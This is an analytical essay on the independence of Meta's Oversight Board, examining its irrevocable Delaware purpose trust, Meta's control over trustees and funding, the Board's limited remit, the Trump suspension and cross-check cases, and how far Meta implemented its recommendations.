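If the Board was a sham, it should never have made Meta give up anything the company valued. Meta would have complied on minor matters and refused or stalled on everything else, and legislators would have cited the Board's existence as a reason to wait. Academics in the data partnerships would have found that the company steered them toward harmless questions.

If Douek is right, the Board would often rule against Meta and win clearer notices, fuller explanations and more chances to appeal. The higher the stakes, the more likely it would be to criticize how Meta had decided and return the decision to Meta. By the same reasoning, the academics would produce careful studies with real findings but avoid the most awkward questions about the platform.

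Meta's apparent loss of interest in the Board by 2026 fits either account, since a company that funded the Board for appearances would stop once the public lost interest, and one that wanted real oversight might stop once it became a nuisance. In Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (January 2025), Ben Wyskida, a spokesperson for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, said that members of Meta's Board had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" and that "the experiment has failed". That is closer to Douek's view than to his group's original one, since Meta would have had no need to sideline a panel that had never constrained it.

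The most useful evidence is therefore what happened when the Board gave a definite answer that Meta disliked. One ruling that Meta obeyed against its own interests would be enough to refute the charge that the Board is a sham. Douek describes a general tendency, so refuting her would take a series of clear answers to hard questions.

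## Whether an irrevocable trust frees the Board from Meta

Since 2019, a trust in Delaware has given Board members most of their protection from retaliation if they give Meta an answer it dislikes. Meta can't take back money it paid into the trust, and it can't dismiss a Board member. But Meta chooses the trustees and decides whether to add more money. In 2026 it cut the Board's funding and discussed ending it, though it didn't reclaim any money it had already given.

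### How the money reaches the Board

Money passes from Meta to the Board's members in three steps:

1. Meta pays it into the Oversight Board Trust. Meta is the trust's settlor, the party that creates and funds it. A professional trust company, Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware, holds the money and keeps the accounts. Several individual trustees serve alongside it and make most of the decisions.
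2. The trust pays the money into a company that it owns, Oversight Board LLC. The individual trustees automatically become the company's managers.
3. The company pays the Board's members and staff under contracts that it signs with them, and covers rent, travel and research.

The managers work out what the Board needs and direct the trust company to send it. The trust company checks that the request follows the agreements and breaks no sanctions or bribery laws, then pays. Meta has no say in these individual payments.

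Meta and the trustees amended the trust agreement three times in 2020 and again on 3 August 2023. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) contains the full text as of that date. The trustees amended the company agreement on the same day, and the Oversight Board (2023) published that too.

At least one of the two agreements has probably changed since. In August 2023 the Board's co-chairs could attend the managers' meetings but had no vote, and any manager could ask them to leave without giving a reason. Under the Board's June 2025 bylaws, every co-chair is a "special manager" who helps to approve the budget and to hire or remove the executive director. This gives the Board's leaders some control over spending, which in 2023 belonged entirely to people Meta had appointed. The bylaws also limit the individual trustees to six, while the 2023 trust agreement allows eleven.

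### Why Facebook chose a purpose trust

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set one up, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Courts were traditionally reluctant to recognize a trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce it, but they made exceptions for charities and for a few modest purposes, such as tending a grave, caring for an animal or paying for masses.

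Facebook's plan didn't fit either exception. Thomas, Duda and Maurer explain in *Independence With a Purpose* that Facebook could hardly name all its users as beneficiaries, and that reviewing a company's decisions about posts is not charity in the legal sense. Facebook could have run the Board as one of its own departments, but then the Board would probably not have been independent enough.

Delaware offered a purpose trust, which holds money for a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. The purpose can be almost anything that is "not impossible of attainment", and the trust can last forever. By contrast, states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, generally limit such trusts to 21 years, and their courts may reject one whose purpose looks frivolous or whose funds look too large for it. Delaware also lets a trust's creator divide up the trustees' powers and keep a veto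 over some of their decisions, and Facebook did both.

But hardly anyone outside the arrangement can enforce it. Facebook's users can't sue as beneficiaries. The company agreement gives enforceable rights only to the company, its owner, and the trustees, managers and directors who run it, not to the Board's own members. The trust agreement mentions a possible "enforcer" under Delaware law but doesn't name one.

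Even Meta's promise to obey the Board is weaker in the trust agreement than elsewhere. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes Meta's promise to carry out rulings on posts as a legal commitment, but in the trust agreement Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" those rulings. The bylaws call them binding, but the trust agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. It seems unlikely that anyone would sue Meta for failing to do what it only said it intended to do.

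### What Meta gave up and what it kept

Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) shows that the trust was irrevocable from the start. Meta gave up its interest in whatever it paid in, but it kept several other powers, which the 2023 agreements set out over about sixty pages.

| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money back from the trust | Nobody | None |
| Adding money | Meta | Free to refuse |
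| Appointing trustees and their chair | Meta | Decides alone |
| Making a trustee resign without cause | Meta | Decides alone, but only around the end of a term |
| Removing a Board member | The managers | None |
| Amending the trust agreement | The individual trustees | Must consent |
| Setting up another company | The trustees | Must consent |
| Moving money to another trust | The trustees | Must consent |
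| Closing the Board's company | The trust | Must consent |

Meta can demand that the trust company swap assets with it, for example by giving Meta cash in return for shares. Whatever Meta puts in must be worth as much as what it takes out, and the trust company decides whether it is, so a swap should not reduce the trust's value. The clause exists to make Meta the owner of the trust's assets for US income tax, so that Meta pays the tax on anything they earn.

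Meta pays for everything the Board does but has no way to punish a single outspoken member, which is a substantial concession. Only the managers can dismiss a member, and never over a ruling. They also need the consent of the individual trustees, but this adds little protection because the managers and trustees are the same people. Under the 2025 bylaws, terms renew automatically for members who want to stay and have done the work, up to the nine-year limit.

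Meta can't recover money already in the trust by shutting the Board down. Before the trust could end, the individual trustees would have to decide that it could no longer fulfil its purpose. Meta, the trust company and the individual trustees would then choose one or more organizations that protect free expression, and the trust company would give them the remaining money.

Meta may also give up any of its powers of appointment and consent by writing to the trustees, but it cannot then take them back. As of August 2023, it still had them all.

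### The people in the middle

The individual trustees are supposed to keep Meta and the Board apart. They appoint the Board's members, approve its budget and ask Meta for more money, but they are not allowed to interfere in the Board's rulings. The trustees are much more exposed to Meta's influence than the Board's members are.

According to Thomas and colleagues, individual trustees originally served five-year terms. Meta and the trustees changed this in 2020. Now, once a trustee has served two years, Meta has six months to tell them to resign, with or without a reason. If it doesn't, the trustee begins a three-year term, and Meta gets the same choice again when that term is about to expire. There is no limit on the number of terms, so Meta repeatedly decides whether a trustee who wants to stay can remain.

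Between these dates Meta's power is narrower, but the company can still remove a trustee if anyone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing that trustee of, for example, gross negligence. Nobody has to prove the accusation first. Meta also picks the chair, who has the deciding vote when the trustees are split.

Each individual trustee earns $200,000 a year and the chair earns $220,000, and both figures rise with inflation from 2019. This is good money for what appears to be a part-time post, and Meta decides who keeps it. So the worry that pay makes people cautious applies more directly to the trustees than to Board members. This matters because the trustees negotiate with Meta over funding.

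There is some evidence that the trustees are independent of Meta. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* listed six trustees in April 2025, including Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Their chair, Stephen Neal, is a former chairman of Levi Strauss. They had distinguished careers before Meta chose them and don't depend on it for their reputations. The same six had signed the 2023 amendment, so Meta doesn't appear to have replaced any of them between then and April 2025. That is reassuring, but Meta was still paying willingly during that period, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the trustees fought Meta over money.

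### A purpose wider than Meta

The trust was originally created to support only one body, a board that would rule on important posts and advise on Facebook's content policies. If Facebook had lost interest, the trust would have had nothing else to support.

Since the August 2023 amendment, the trust may support "one or more structures" that review content decisions on one or more online platforms, whether or not Meta owns them. It may also fund bodies that arise under a law or regulation. This addition prepared the way for the trust to finance Appeals Centre Europe, which settles users' disputes with several platforms under EU law.

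With the wider purpose, the Board could, at least in principle, continue after Meta loses interest in it. Any US person or company may add money to the trust if the trust company accepts it, and a platform that did so would be declaring its intention to follow the Board's rulings on posts. The trustees would also find it harder to conclude that the purpose had become impossible, because the Board could still review other platforms.

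Meta still has a say in how the trustees use this freedom. They need its consent to set up a new company or to move the money to another trust with a similar purpose. They may not need a new company, because the existing one can carry on any lawful business that serves the trust's purpose, as its managers determine. The 2023 text doesn't obviously stop the managers from using it to review posts for another platform. But they would need a paying customer, and while they set up the business, Meta could still decide whether to keep them in their roles.

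No other large platform seems eager for this level of outside scrutiny. In May 2026, Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that other companies had "not yet embraced" it.

### From $130 million to a $13 million top-up

Facebook's first commitment, $130 million in December 2019, was meant to last six years, an average of nearly $22 million a year. Harris wrote that Facebook intended to keep funding the Board and would use annual reports from the Board and the trust to assess how much more money the Board needed.

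Meta added $150 million in 2022, well before those six years were up. When the Oversight Board announced the money, Neal, who chairs the trustees, called it "a vote of confidence in the work of the Board". By then the Board had issued 25 decisions and 118 recommendations, many critical of the company. In 2024 Meta reportedly made a further commitment of at least $30 million a year.

Neal's phrase was apt, because this is how the bylaws describe renewal. It works like this:

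1. The trust prepares annual reports, which Meta reviews to judge the Board's "operational and procedural effectiveness".
2. The individual trustees review the company's operations and ask Meta for more money.
3. The trust company may send Meta its own financial report and recommend an amount.
4. Meta decides. It may follow the recommendation or not, "in its sole and absolute discretion".

Meta, whose decisions the Board reviews, evaluates the Board and then sets its budget. In theory, Meta evaluates only how well the Board runs, not what it decides. But nobody can check whether the Board's decisions affected the budget, and Meta doesn't have to explain how it chose the amount.

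When Meta and the Board bargain over money, Meta also knows almost exactly when the Board will run out. The trust company must send Meta accounts for the trust and the Board's company by the third day of every month. At least twice a year, Meta meets the managers, the co-chairs and the Board's director to discuss plans, including staffing and projected spending. There is an ordinary reason for this, since Meta is a listed company and has to report its finances. The rules for the meetings forbid any discussion of cases.

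In March 2026, Turner (2026) wrote on Meta's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board had become "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". A month later, Platformer reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned to do so again in 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop funding the Board entirely after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs.

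Meta and the Board were negotiating a compromise. One option was for the trust to break with Meta and set up a new organization to do similar work for other platforms. The 2023 amendment had made this kind of plan possible.

Platformer's sources didn't describe the cuts as punishment for a ruling. Meta was moving much of its safety work from people to automated systems, and it wanted to save money for its AI data centers. The Board's budget is tiny next to what those cost, so the saving can't have mattered much. Meta probably no longer thought the Board was worth the money, whether because the public had stopped caring or because politics had changed. The Board is no safer in that case, because it can lose its funding without having offended anyone.

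In May, Meta agreed to provide more funding for the Board. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that the exact amount was undisclosed, but Reuters soon put it at $13 million. *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* (heise online) called the payment surprising. The money went into the irrevocable trust, and Carozza wrote that it would secure the Board's operations through 2028.

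At $30 million a year, $13 million lasts a little over five months. Running the Board at that rate for the 31 months from June 2026 to the end of 2028 would cost about $78 million. The other $65 million would have to come from money already in the trust, payments Meta had promised earlier, or savings from running a smaller Board. Since Meta had already signaled further cuts, those savings would probably make up a large part of it.

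Carozza also welcomed Meta's renewed commitment to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them and respond publicly to recommendations. The bylaws already required Meta to respond to recommendations and supply the information the Board reasonably needed, but meeting existing obligations can seem generous when a company threatens to leave.

The top-up left open what would happen after 2028.

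### Why irrevocability was the wrong thing to watch

The trust's money is irrevocable, as announcements about it have tended to stress, so Meta can't take it back after a bad week, and the Board can finish its current cases whatever Meta thinks of them. In the early years, when the trust held several years' worth of funding, it gave the Board real security.

But this protection weakens as the Board spends the money. With six years of funding, the Board can annoy Meta with little immediate risk, but once it has only one year left, it has to think about who will pay for the next. The trust is irrevocable in both cases, so the number of years of spending it holds is a much better measure of the Board's independence. Since May 2026, the Board has offered no assurance beyond the end of 2028.

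Meta can't take back money it has already paid into the trust, but the trust doesn't protect money Meta has only promised. The trust agreement doesn't require anyone to contribute more, apart from some insurance and legal costs during the trust's first months. A separate contract could bind Meta to a schedule of payments. Without one, Meta could cut the Board's future funding even though the trust is irrevocable.

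### Does the money make members cautious?

Klonick told Platformer she suspected that members pushed back less because Meta's money paid them. Members do have pay to lose, although it is unclear how much. The company pays them quarterly, and each member's contract sets the amount. The bylaws and the trust and company agreements don't give a figure for members, although trustees' pay is public.

The Board's rulings don't fit a crude version of her claim. It has overturned Meta in most of its cases. In April 2025, in its first rulings after Meta loosened its hate speech rules, the Board let some posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms stay up but ordered the company to remove others that contained racist slurs. According to InnovationAus, Meta welcomed the decisions that left posts up or restored them, but didn't address the rest. In December 2025 the Board publicly admitted to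 "frustrations" in its work with Meta. In October 2026, with nothing settled beyond 2028, its co-chairs criticized the company again.

A more careful version of the argument is consistent with this evidence. Meta can't cut an individual member's pay, so no member has a personal reason to vote its way on a particular post, and such rulings do Meta little harm anyway. But all the members have an interest in the Board's survival. If that makes them cautious, they should avoid some subjects, especially any that threaten Meta's income. The Board's silence in 2025 about scam advertising and Meta's chatbots is what one would expect if they were cautious in this way.

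The silence has other explanations. The 2025 bylaws left advertisements, among other things, for some future expansion of the Board's work, and private messages were off limits. Carozza's explanation is that the Board had behaved too much like a court, which would also have kept it silent on anything that no case had raised. All three causes could have contributed, and the evidence can't show which ones did.

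Term limits are a small argument against Klonick. Most current members joined in 2020, so the nine-year limit will force them out in 2029 even if Meta keeps funding the Board. If Meta stopped funding it after 2028, they would lose only a few months' pay. They may care deeply about the Board's future, but no longer mainly because of their pay.

Unlike the Board's members, its staff have no nine-year limit, and the Board is presumably the main job for most of them. They prepare the cases and carry out the research, so layoffs reduce what the Board can do, however willing its members are to criticize Meta. A Board with half the staff might be just as critical of Meta in each decision but issue fewer decisions. An outsider who tracked only the share of decisions that went against Meta would see no change.

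Meta's money probably hasn't changed how members vote on posts. It may have made the Board slower to challenge Meta on matters outside its cases, and it certainly affects how much work the Board can do.

### Would an endowment have solved the problem?

The obvious remedy is for Meta to fund the trust with a single payment. The trust agreement already allows the trust to last forever, but the trust does not have enough money to do so.

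Endowing the Board would take a large but not unrealistic sum. Endowments commonly spend about 4% of their value each year, in the hope that investment returns will cover both the spending and inflation. At that rate, a Board costing $30 million a year would need about $750 million. The $280 million Meta committed in 2019 and 2022 would, as an endowment, have supported only about $11 million a year. $750 million is less than a twentieth of what Meta expected to take in from ads for scams and banned goods in 2024.

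The trustees would also have to invest differently. Unless Meta consents to something else, they must keep the money in one US government money market fund, which is about as safe as a bank deposit but earns little over the long run. In 2020 and 2021, such funds paid almost nothing. Thomas and colleagues say the restriction was meant to ensure that the cash would be there, and it makes sense for money that the Board will spend within a few years. But it rules out an endowment unless Meta agrees to lift it.

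There are reasonable arguments against endowing the Board. In 2019 nobody knew whether it would work, and its slow output in the first three years didn't clearly justify permanent funding. A body that never has to ask for money can become slow, expensive or eccentric, and because the trust has no beneficiaries, few people would be in a position to complain. Someone should be able to question whether the Board is worth its cost, but the only party doing so is Meta, the company the Board exists to criticize.

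A rolling commitment would have been a cheaper fix. Meta could have kept five years of funding in the trust and topped it up annually, so that a decision to stop would have taken effect five years later. At $30 million a year, the trust would have held about $150 million at any time, roughly what Meta paid in during 2022. Meta would have kept the right to leave, but it couldn't have used the threat of leaving to win anything in the short term. The original six years of funding came close to this, except that nothing obliged Meta to top them up.

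Neither plan would have changed Meta's power over the trustees, who would still owe their posts to the company. Meta could fix that by giving up its right to make trustees resign and letting them choose their successors, which would cost less than fixing the funding.

A full endowment could pay the Board's members and staff forever, but only Meta could restore posts on Facebook. The Board would also still depend on Meta for the facts of each case, since Meta prepares the case files and maintains the software in which the Board reads them.

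## What the Board may examine and what Meta must tell it

When a post reaches the Board, the charter allows it to ask Meta for information, interpret Meta's content rules, order the company to leave the post up or take it down, confirm or reverse a measure such as a warning screen, and publish its reasons. The Board can also advise Meta on its content policies, either as part of a case or when Meta asks. The charter grants the Board "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined" in it.

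The list leaves out advertising, product design and the ranking algorithms that determine how many people see a post. The Board can decide whether a false post stays on Facebook, but it has no authority over the algorithms that may have shown the post to ten million people. It can comment on those algorithms only in its advice.

### What users can appeal and what Meta can refer

The Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025 let Meta bring far more to the Board than users can.

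| Subject | Can a user appeal? | Can Meta refer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Yes | Yes |
| Profiles, pages, groups and events | Only "in the future" | Yes |
| Advertisements | Only "in the future" | Yes |
| Private messages, WhatsApp and Marketplace listings | No | Not unless Meta lifts the exclusion |
| Ranking algorithms and product design | No | Not listed, though Meta may ask for advice on its content policies |

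The Board can't add to this list by itself. Meta may change the rules on what users can appeal, but it must first consult the Board, and the trustees must agree in their role as managers of the Board's company. The trustees can't refuse unreasonably. The Board has more protection under a separate article, which sets out Meta's own commitments, including which services the Board can't review. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to take away any authority that article has already given them.

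The law also limits the Board's remit. The Board cannot hear a case if the post is illegal in a country connected to it and a ruling to allow the post could lead to government action against Meta. Meta decides whether a case meets this test and must tell the Board why. The exclusion is understandable because Meta's staff could be arrested over a user's post, but it also keeps the Board from hearing some of the cases in which a government is pressing hardest for censorship.

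The remit has grown since the Board started work. From April 2021, users could appeal against posts Facebook left up, not only those it removed, a change Kastrenakes called a significant expansion in The Verge. The next big extension, to account bans, came five years later and so far covers only cases that Meta chooses.

### The 2026 pilot on account bans

Meta referred the first case, sending the Board five posts from an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that it had permanently disabled in 2025. Two of the posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company. Even then, it removed only a post that called her a "whore" after its first review. It identified the threats and banned the account in a second review.

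The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban but criticized how Meta bans people in general. SMEX, a digital rights group, considered this broader criticism the real focus of the decision.

Meta answered all of the Board's questions. It said that when Instagram accounts break its rules, it blocks them from broadcasting live for a while rather than temporarily suspending them, and eventually bans them if the violations continue. It had blocked this account from live broadcasting ten times, although the threats were in ordinary posts. The Board also found that a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes according to one of Meta's public pages, but after ten according to another.

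More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, most of them from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some had appealed and been rejected within moments. The Board could not take their cases because its charter and bylaws don't let users appeal account bans to it. The commenters wanted someone to examine bans that were harder to defend than the easy case Meta had referred.

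The Board treated the decision as a pilot, so it offers principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. The principles include giving banned users detailed reasons and letting them explain their side in writing. Meta has to respond to recommendations but not to principles. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so the pilot may prove more useful than its immediate result suggests.

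### What Meta has to hand over

Meta must give the Board a few basic facts about every case it takes:

- a copy of the post and details of where it appeared
- basic information about the person who posted or reported it
- a history of what moderators did with it
- Meta's reasons for its final decision, with the rule it applied

The Board can ask for more information, such as how many people saw the post, who reported it or what Meta did with similar posts. The bylaws say only that Meta "may" provide it. Meta can refuse if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, that supplying it isn't technically feasible, that lawyer-client confidentiality covers it, or that there are legal, privacy or safety concerns. The clause doesn't provide for an appeal if Meta refuses.

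Some of these grounds are reasonable. The Board shouldn't receive a user's private messages just because it is curious, and any company would protect its legal advice. The first ground is more troublesome because it lets a narrow remit limit what the Board can find out. If the Board may decide only whether a post or account stays, Meta can argue that the Board doesn't need to know how the ranking software treated that post or account. Facebook used this ground, among others, in the Board's most famous case.

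### The Trump suspension

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video telling the rioters to go home. In it he repeated his claim that the election had been stolen and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video after 80 minutes. Trump then posted a statement that called his supporters "great patriots" and told them to remember the day forever. Facebook removed the statement within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely.

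Two weeks later, Facebook referred the suspension to the Board. It asked whether it had been right to bar Trump indefinitely, and requested advice on suspending political leaders. Trump could not have brought the case himself, because users had no right to appeal account suspensions. His representatives did argue, in a statement to the Board, that neither post could be seen as a threat to public safety. The Board also received 9,666 public comments, nearly all from the United States and Canada.

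In *Former President Trump's suspension*, issued on 5 May 2021, the Oversight Board agreed that both posts had praised people engaged in violence and that Facebook was justified in suspending Trump while the danger lasted. But it found no rule that allowed an indefinite suspension. Facebook's published penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. The Board wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by inventing a vague punishment and then asking the Board to resolve the matter. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty and justify it.

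Returning the decision to Facebook was defensible. The Board's job is to check Facebook's decisions against the company's rules and values and against human rights standards, and Facebook had no rule for this situation. If the members had picked a number of years, they would have been writing Facebook's penalty rules. But returning the decision also let the company under review make the final decision in the Board's biggest case up to then.

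The Board had put 46 questions to Facebook. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board published what the unanswered questions were about:

- how the News Feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts
- whether Facebook had studied those design choices in relation to 6 January, or planned to
- rule-breaking posts by Trump's followers
- how Facebook had treated other political figures and other posts
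- whether politicians or their staff had contacted Facebook about the suspension
- whether suspending an account affected advertisers' ability to target its followers

Facebook cited every ground for refusal that the bylaws allow, and the Board didn't say which ground applied to which question. The company answered 37 of the 46 questions in full, so it wasn't obstructing the Board generally, but its refusals covered much of what an outsider would most want to know about Facebook's own part in the riot. Although the Board could judge Trump's conduct from two short posts, it needed data that only Facebook had to assess the company's.

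The Board's members instead recommended that Facebook conduct a comprehensive and open review of how its design and policies might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election and to the violence. The Board cannot pursue a question that Facebook refuses to answer, but Facebook must reply publicly to a recommendation.

Facebook replied on 4 June, well before the six-month deadline. It suspended Trump for two years from 7 January 2021 (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). It also published a new scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest, from one month to two years, and gave Trump the maximum. This met the Board's demand for a clear rule, but Facebook wrote the rule five months after the offence. At the end of the two years, Facebook would consult experts and extend the suspension if there was still a serious risk to public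 safety. The company restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. Douek (2021) had pointed out in *Facebook’s Responses in the Trump Case* that two years was too short to keep him off the platform through the next presidential election.

Facebook (2021) classed the request for a review of its role in the riot as one it was "implementing in part". In practice, it pointed to an existing research partnership with outside academics and said that elected officials should lead any objective review. Douek called this extremely disappointing and noted a BuzzFeed report that Facebook had examined its role internally before the Board ruled. Just Security, a law and policy site, also concluded that the company had avoided two of the most sensitive aspects of the case.

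### Cross-check

The Trump case also drew attention to cross-check, a system that gave prominent users an extra review. When software or a moderator marked an ordinary user's post as a violation, Facebook normally removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, other staff reviewed the post again, and it could stay up in the meantime. Facebook told the Board that this was meant to reduce mistakes on "high-profile" accounts. It also disclosed that reviewers or software had marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations before the company decided they weren't.

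Douek credits the Board's ruling with revealing that cross-check existed. Facebook pointed out that it had described the system in a 2018 blog post, so it wasn't completely secret, but the Board was right that the public knew very little about it. The Board asked Facebook to explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and to report how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones.

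Facebook said it would fully implement the first request and published a short description, which Douek thought added almost nothing. It refused the second, saying that tracking the error rate wasn't feasible because its systems for measuring accuracy weren't designed for the "small number of decisions" that went through cross-check. Douek considered error-rate data basic quality assurance. Facebook's excuse is also rather odd, because a small number of decisions should be easier to check by hand.

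Three months later, in September 2021, Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal revealed how large the system was in the first of the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*, Horwitz found that cross-check had "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the rules and covered millions of people.

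In October 2021 the Board said publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. The company had not mentioned the system when it referred the Trump case, even though it was asking for advice about political leaders, many of whom were probably on the cross-check lists. It disclosed the system only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook conceded that it could mislead people by saying cross-check applied to a small number of decisions.

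By then Facebook had asked the Board for a formal opinion on the program, and the Board accepted the request that month. On its page about the referral, Meta asks how to balance fair and objective enforcement with the need for flexibility, and how to improve the way it runs parts of the system. These questions assume that cross-check should continue. The Board took 14 months to answer them.

The Board's opinion, published in December 2022, went beyond the questions it was asked. Meta had told the Board that cross-check served the company's human rights commitments, but the Board concluded that the program "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Engadget reported the finding under the headline *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s cross-check program* describes the opinion as an examination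 of how the company treats its most powerful users.

Meta replied that it had built cross-check to avoid wrongly removing posts. In 2023 it accepted most of the Board's recommendations, at least in part. It said in an update to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that the changes would make the program "more effective, accountable and equitable". It refused to label the accounts that cross-check protected, so users still can't see which ones get special treatment.

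Even the Board apparently can't always see how Meta chooses accounts for cross-check. After Meta wrongly removed a "No Kings" protest account before the 2026 midterms, the Board's co-chairs said publicly that it "remains unclear" why such accounts were not in the program, which can protect important civic groups. The Board had published its opinion on cross-check almost four years earlier.

### Small cases and large disclosures

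Defenders of the Board can point to cross-check as a success. Facebook had asked about Trump's suspension, and the Board used the case to get information about this system, which covered millions of accounts. Facebook also published details of how it counts strikes against users, which it had mostly not disclosed before. Douek was disappointed with Facebook's replies in the case, but she thought this open exchange between the company and the Board was the main benefit of the arrangement, and wrote that she was "learning a lot" from it.

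The exchange led Facebook to correct its false statement to the Board that it had never applied its newsworthiness allowance to Trump's accounts. The allowance lets a post that breaks the rules stay up if the public interest in seeing it is great enough. While gathering data in response to the Board's recommendations, Facebook discovered that it had used the allowance in August 2019 for a video of a rally at which Trump mocked a man's weight.

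Good Authority noted that the Board had published what it asked Facebook and what Facebook wouldn't provide, and thought this made the Board quite different from a court. Journalists and legislators who read about the refusals knew what to ask next.

This is a good reply, and it shows that the Board can take up important matters despite its narrow remit. But the Board learned of cross-check because Facebook mentioned it, and learned the program's size because an employee leaked documents. The Board's procedures gave it no way to find out that the phrase "small number of decisions" was misleading. To its credit, Facebook corrected the newsworthiness claim itself, but only after the Board had ruled on the case.

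The Board depends on Meta less for facts about a single post, because it can consult its own experts and invite comments from anyone. In the account case, the journalist described harassment that Meta may not have known about, and the Board's research showed that one of the five posts gave a false location for a photograph. Outsiders can often find out what a post means, who made it and whom it has hurt, but they usually can't find out how many people are on an internal list, how often reviewers make mistakes or how an algorithm treats a certain kind of post.

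### The silence of 2025

In 2025, most of the damaging news about Meta was about matters no user could have brought to the Board. Besides the reports about scam advertising and Meta's chatbots, Platformer lists testimony that Meta suppressed research into child safety in virtual reality, and a judge's statement that its lawyers had ordered staff to block or delete research on teenagers' mental health. According to other disclosures, Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, and users had to be caught trying to traffic people for sex 17 times before they lost their accounts. Meta denied or disputed much of this, and by December the Board had said nothing about any of it.

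Carozza, who blamed the habit of acting like a court, agreed that the Board could say much more about general issues. He said it was planning consultations on child safety.

Carozza's explanation is believable, and it amounts to an admission that the silence was partly the Board's own choice. The charter stops the Board from issuing orders about advertising or chatbots, but the co-chairs can still publish a statement without a case, as the Board showed when it welcomed Meta's fact-checking plans in January 2025. The Board could have commented on bad news in the same way.

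By October 2026 the co-chairs had become more outspoken. Their election statement, issued outside any case, criticized Meta for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, though users can't appeal to the Board about ads. They also complained that Meta had never published the measures of its election work's success that the Board requested after Brazil's 2022 vote. Still, the statement was about wrongful removals and missed violations, which are the Board's usual subjects, so criticizing what Meta earns from scams would be a bigger step.

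### Who chooses the questions

The Board reached its own conclusions in all three cases described above. It rejected the penalty Facebook had chosen for Trump, found that cross-check was serving business interests, and upheld the Instagram ban but criticized the system behind it. Nothing suggests that Meta dictated these conclusions. But Meta had brought all three cases to the Board, and most of what the members knew about its internal systems came from Meta or, for cross-check, from the press. The Board can therefore decide cases independently and still depend on Meta for which cases it gets and much of what it knows about them.

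This makes the fall in referrals in 2026 more serious than it sounds. In April, Platformer reported, citing unnamed sources who gave no figures, that Meta had been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions in recent months. Meta had, however, referred at least two substantial matters not long before. Turner's report on the second half of 2025 mentions the account review and a request for advice on Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts.

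The Board depends on Meta to refer account bans and to request advice on programs like cross-check, because users can appeal only about individual posts. Without referrals, the Board could address these subjects only through posts that happened to raise them. It would still have enough cases to review. Users sent it 193,137 in the last three months of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report*, and it published decisions on five.

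A slowdown in referrals is also hard to object to, because the bylaws set no minimum number. Meta has promised to send the Board significant and difficult cases, but it picks them by its own internal criteria. If Meta decided that no cases met those criteria, the Board could not easily prove that it had broken its promise.

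## Whether rulings and recommendations changed what Meta did

In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Since it opened, the Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025 and issued more than 200 decisions by December 2025.

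Meta's own appeals system handles far more cases than the Oversight Board decides. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules alone, according to the Board's five-year review. At that rate, the number of cases the Board decides in a year equals the number of hate speech appeals Meta receives in 23 seconds.

The Board's frequent rulings against Meta are less tough than they look. Of its 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake, so losing had very little consequence for the company. Users still benefited, because Meta might never have looked at those posts again if the Board hadn't asked about them.

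Nearly 60% of the appeals in 2024 came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and only 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Carozza thinks the Board does the most good in the global South, but because most appeals come from elsewhere, the Board has to pick cases from there deliberately. The Board will affect most users, wherever they live, only if Meta acts on its recommendations.

### What the 75% figure counts

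In December 2025 the Board wrote that Meta had "implemented 75%" of its more than 300 recommendations, but that figure included unfinished work. The Board's annual report four months earlier had given almost the same figure, 74%, as the share that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it was already doing.

A committee of Board members does the classifying, as the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains, using both public information and internal data from Meta. These were the totals on 18 August 2025:

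| The Board's assessment | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta published proof that it had done what the Board asked | 60 | 19% |
| Meta published proof that it had done part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta said it had done the work or already did it, but published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
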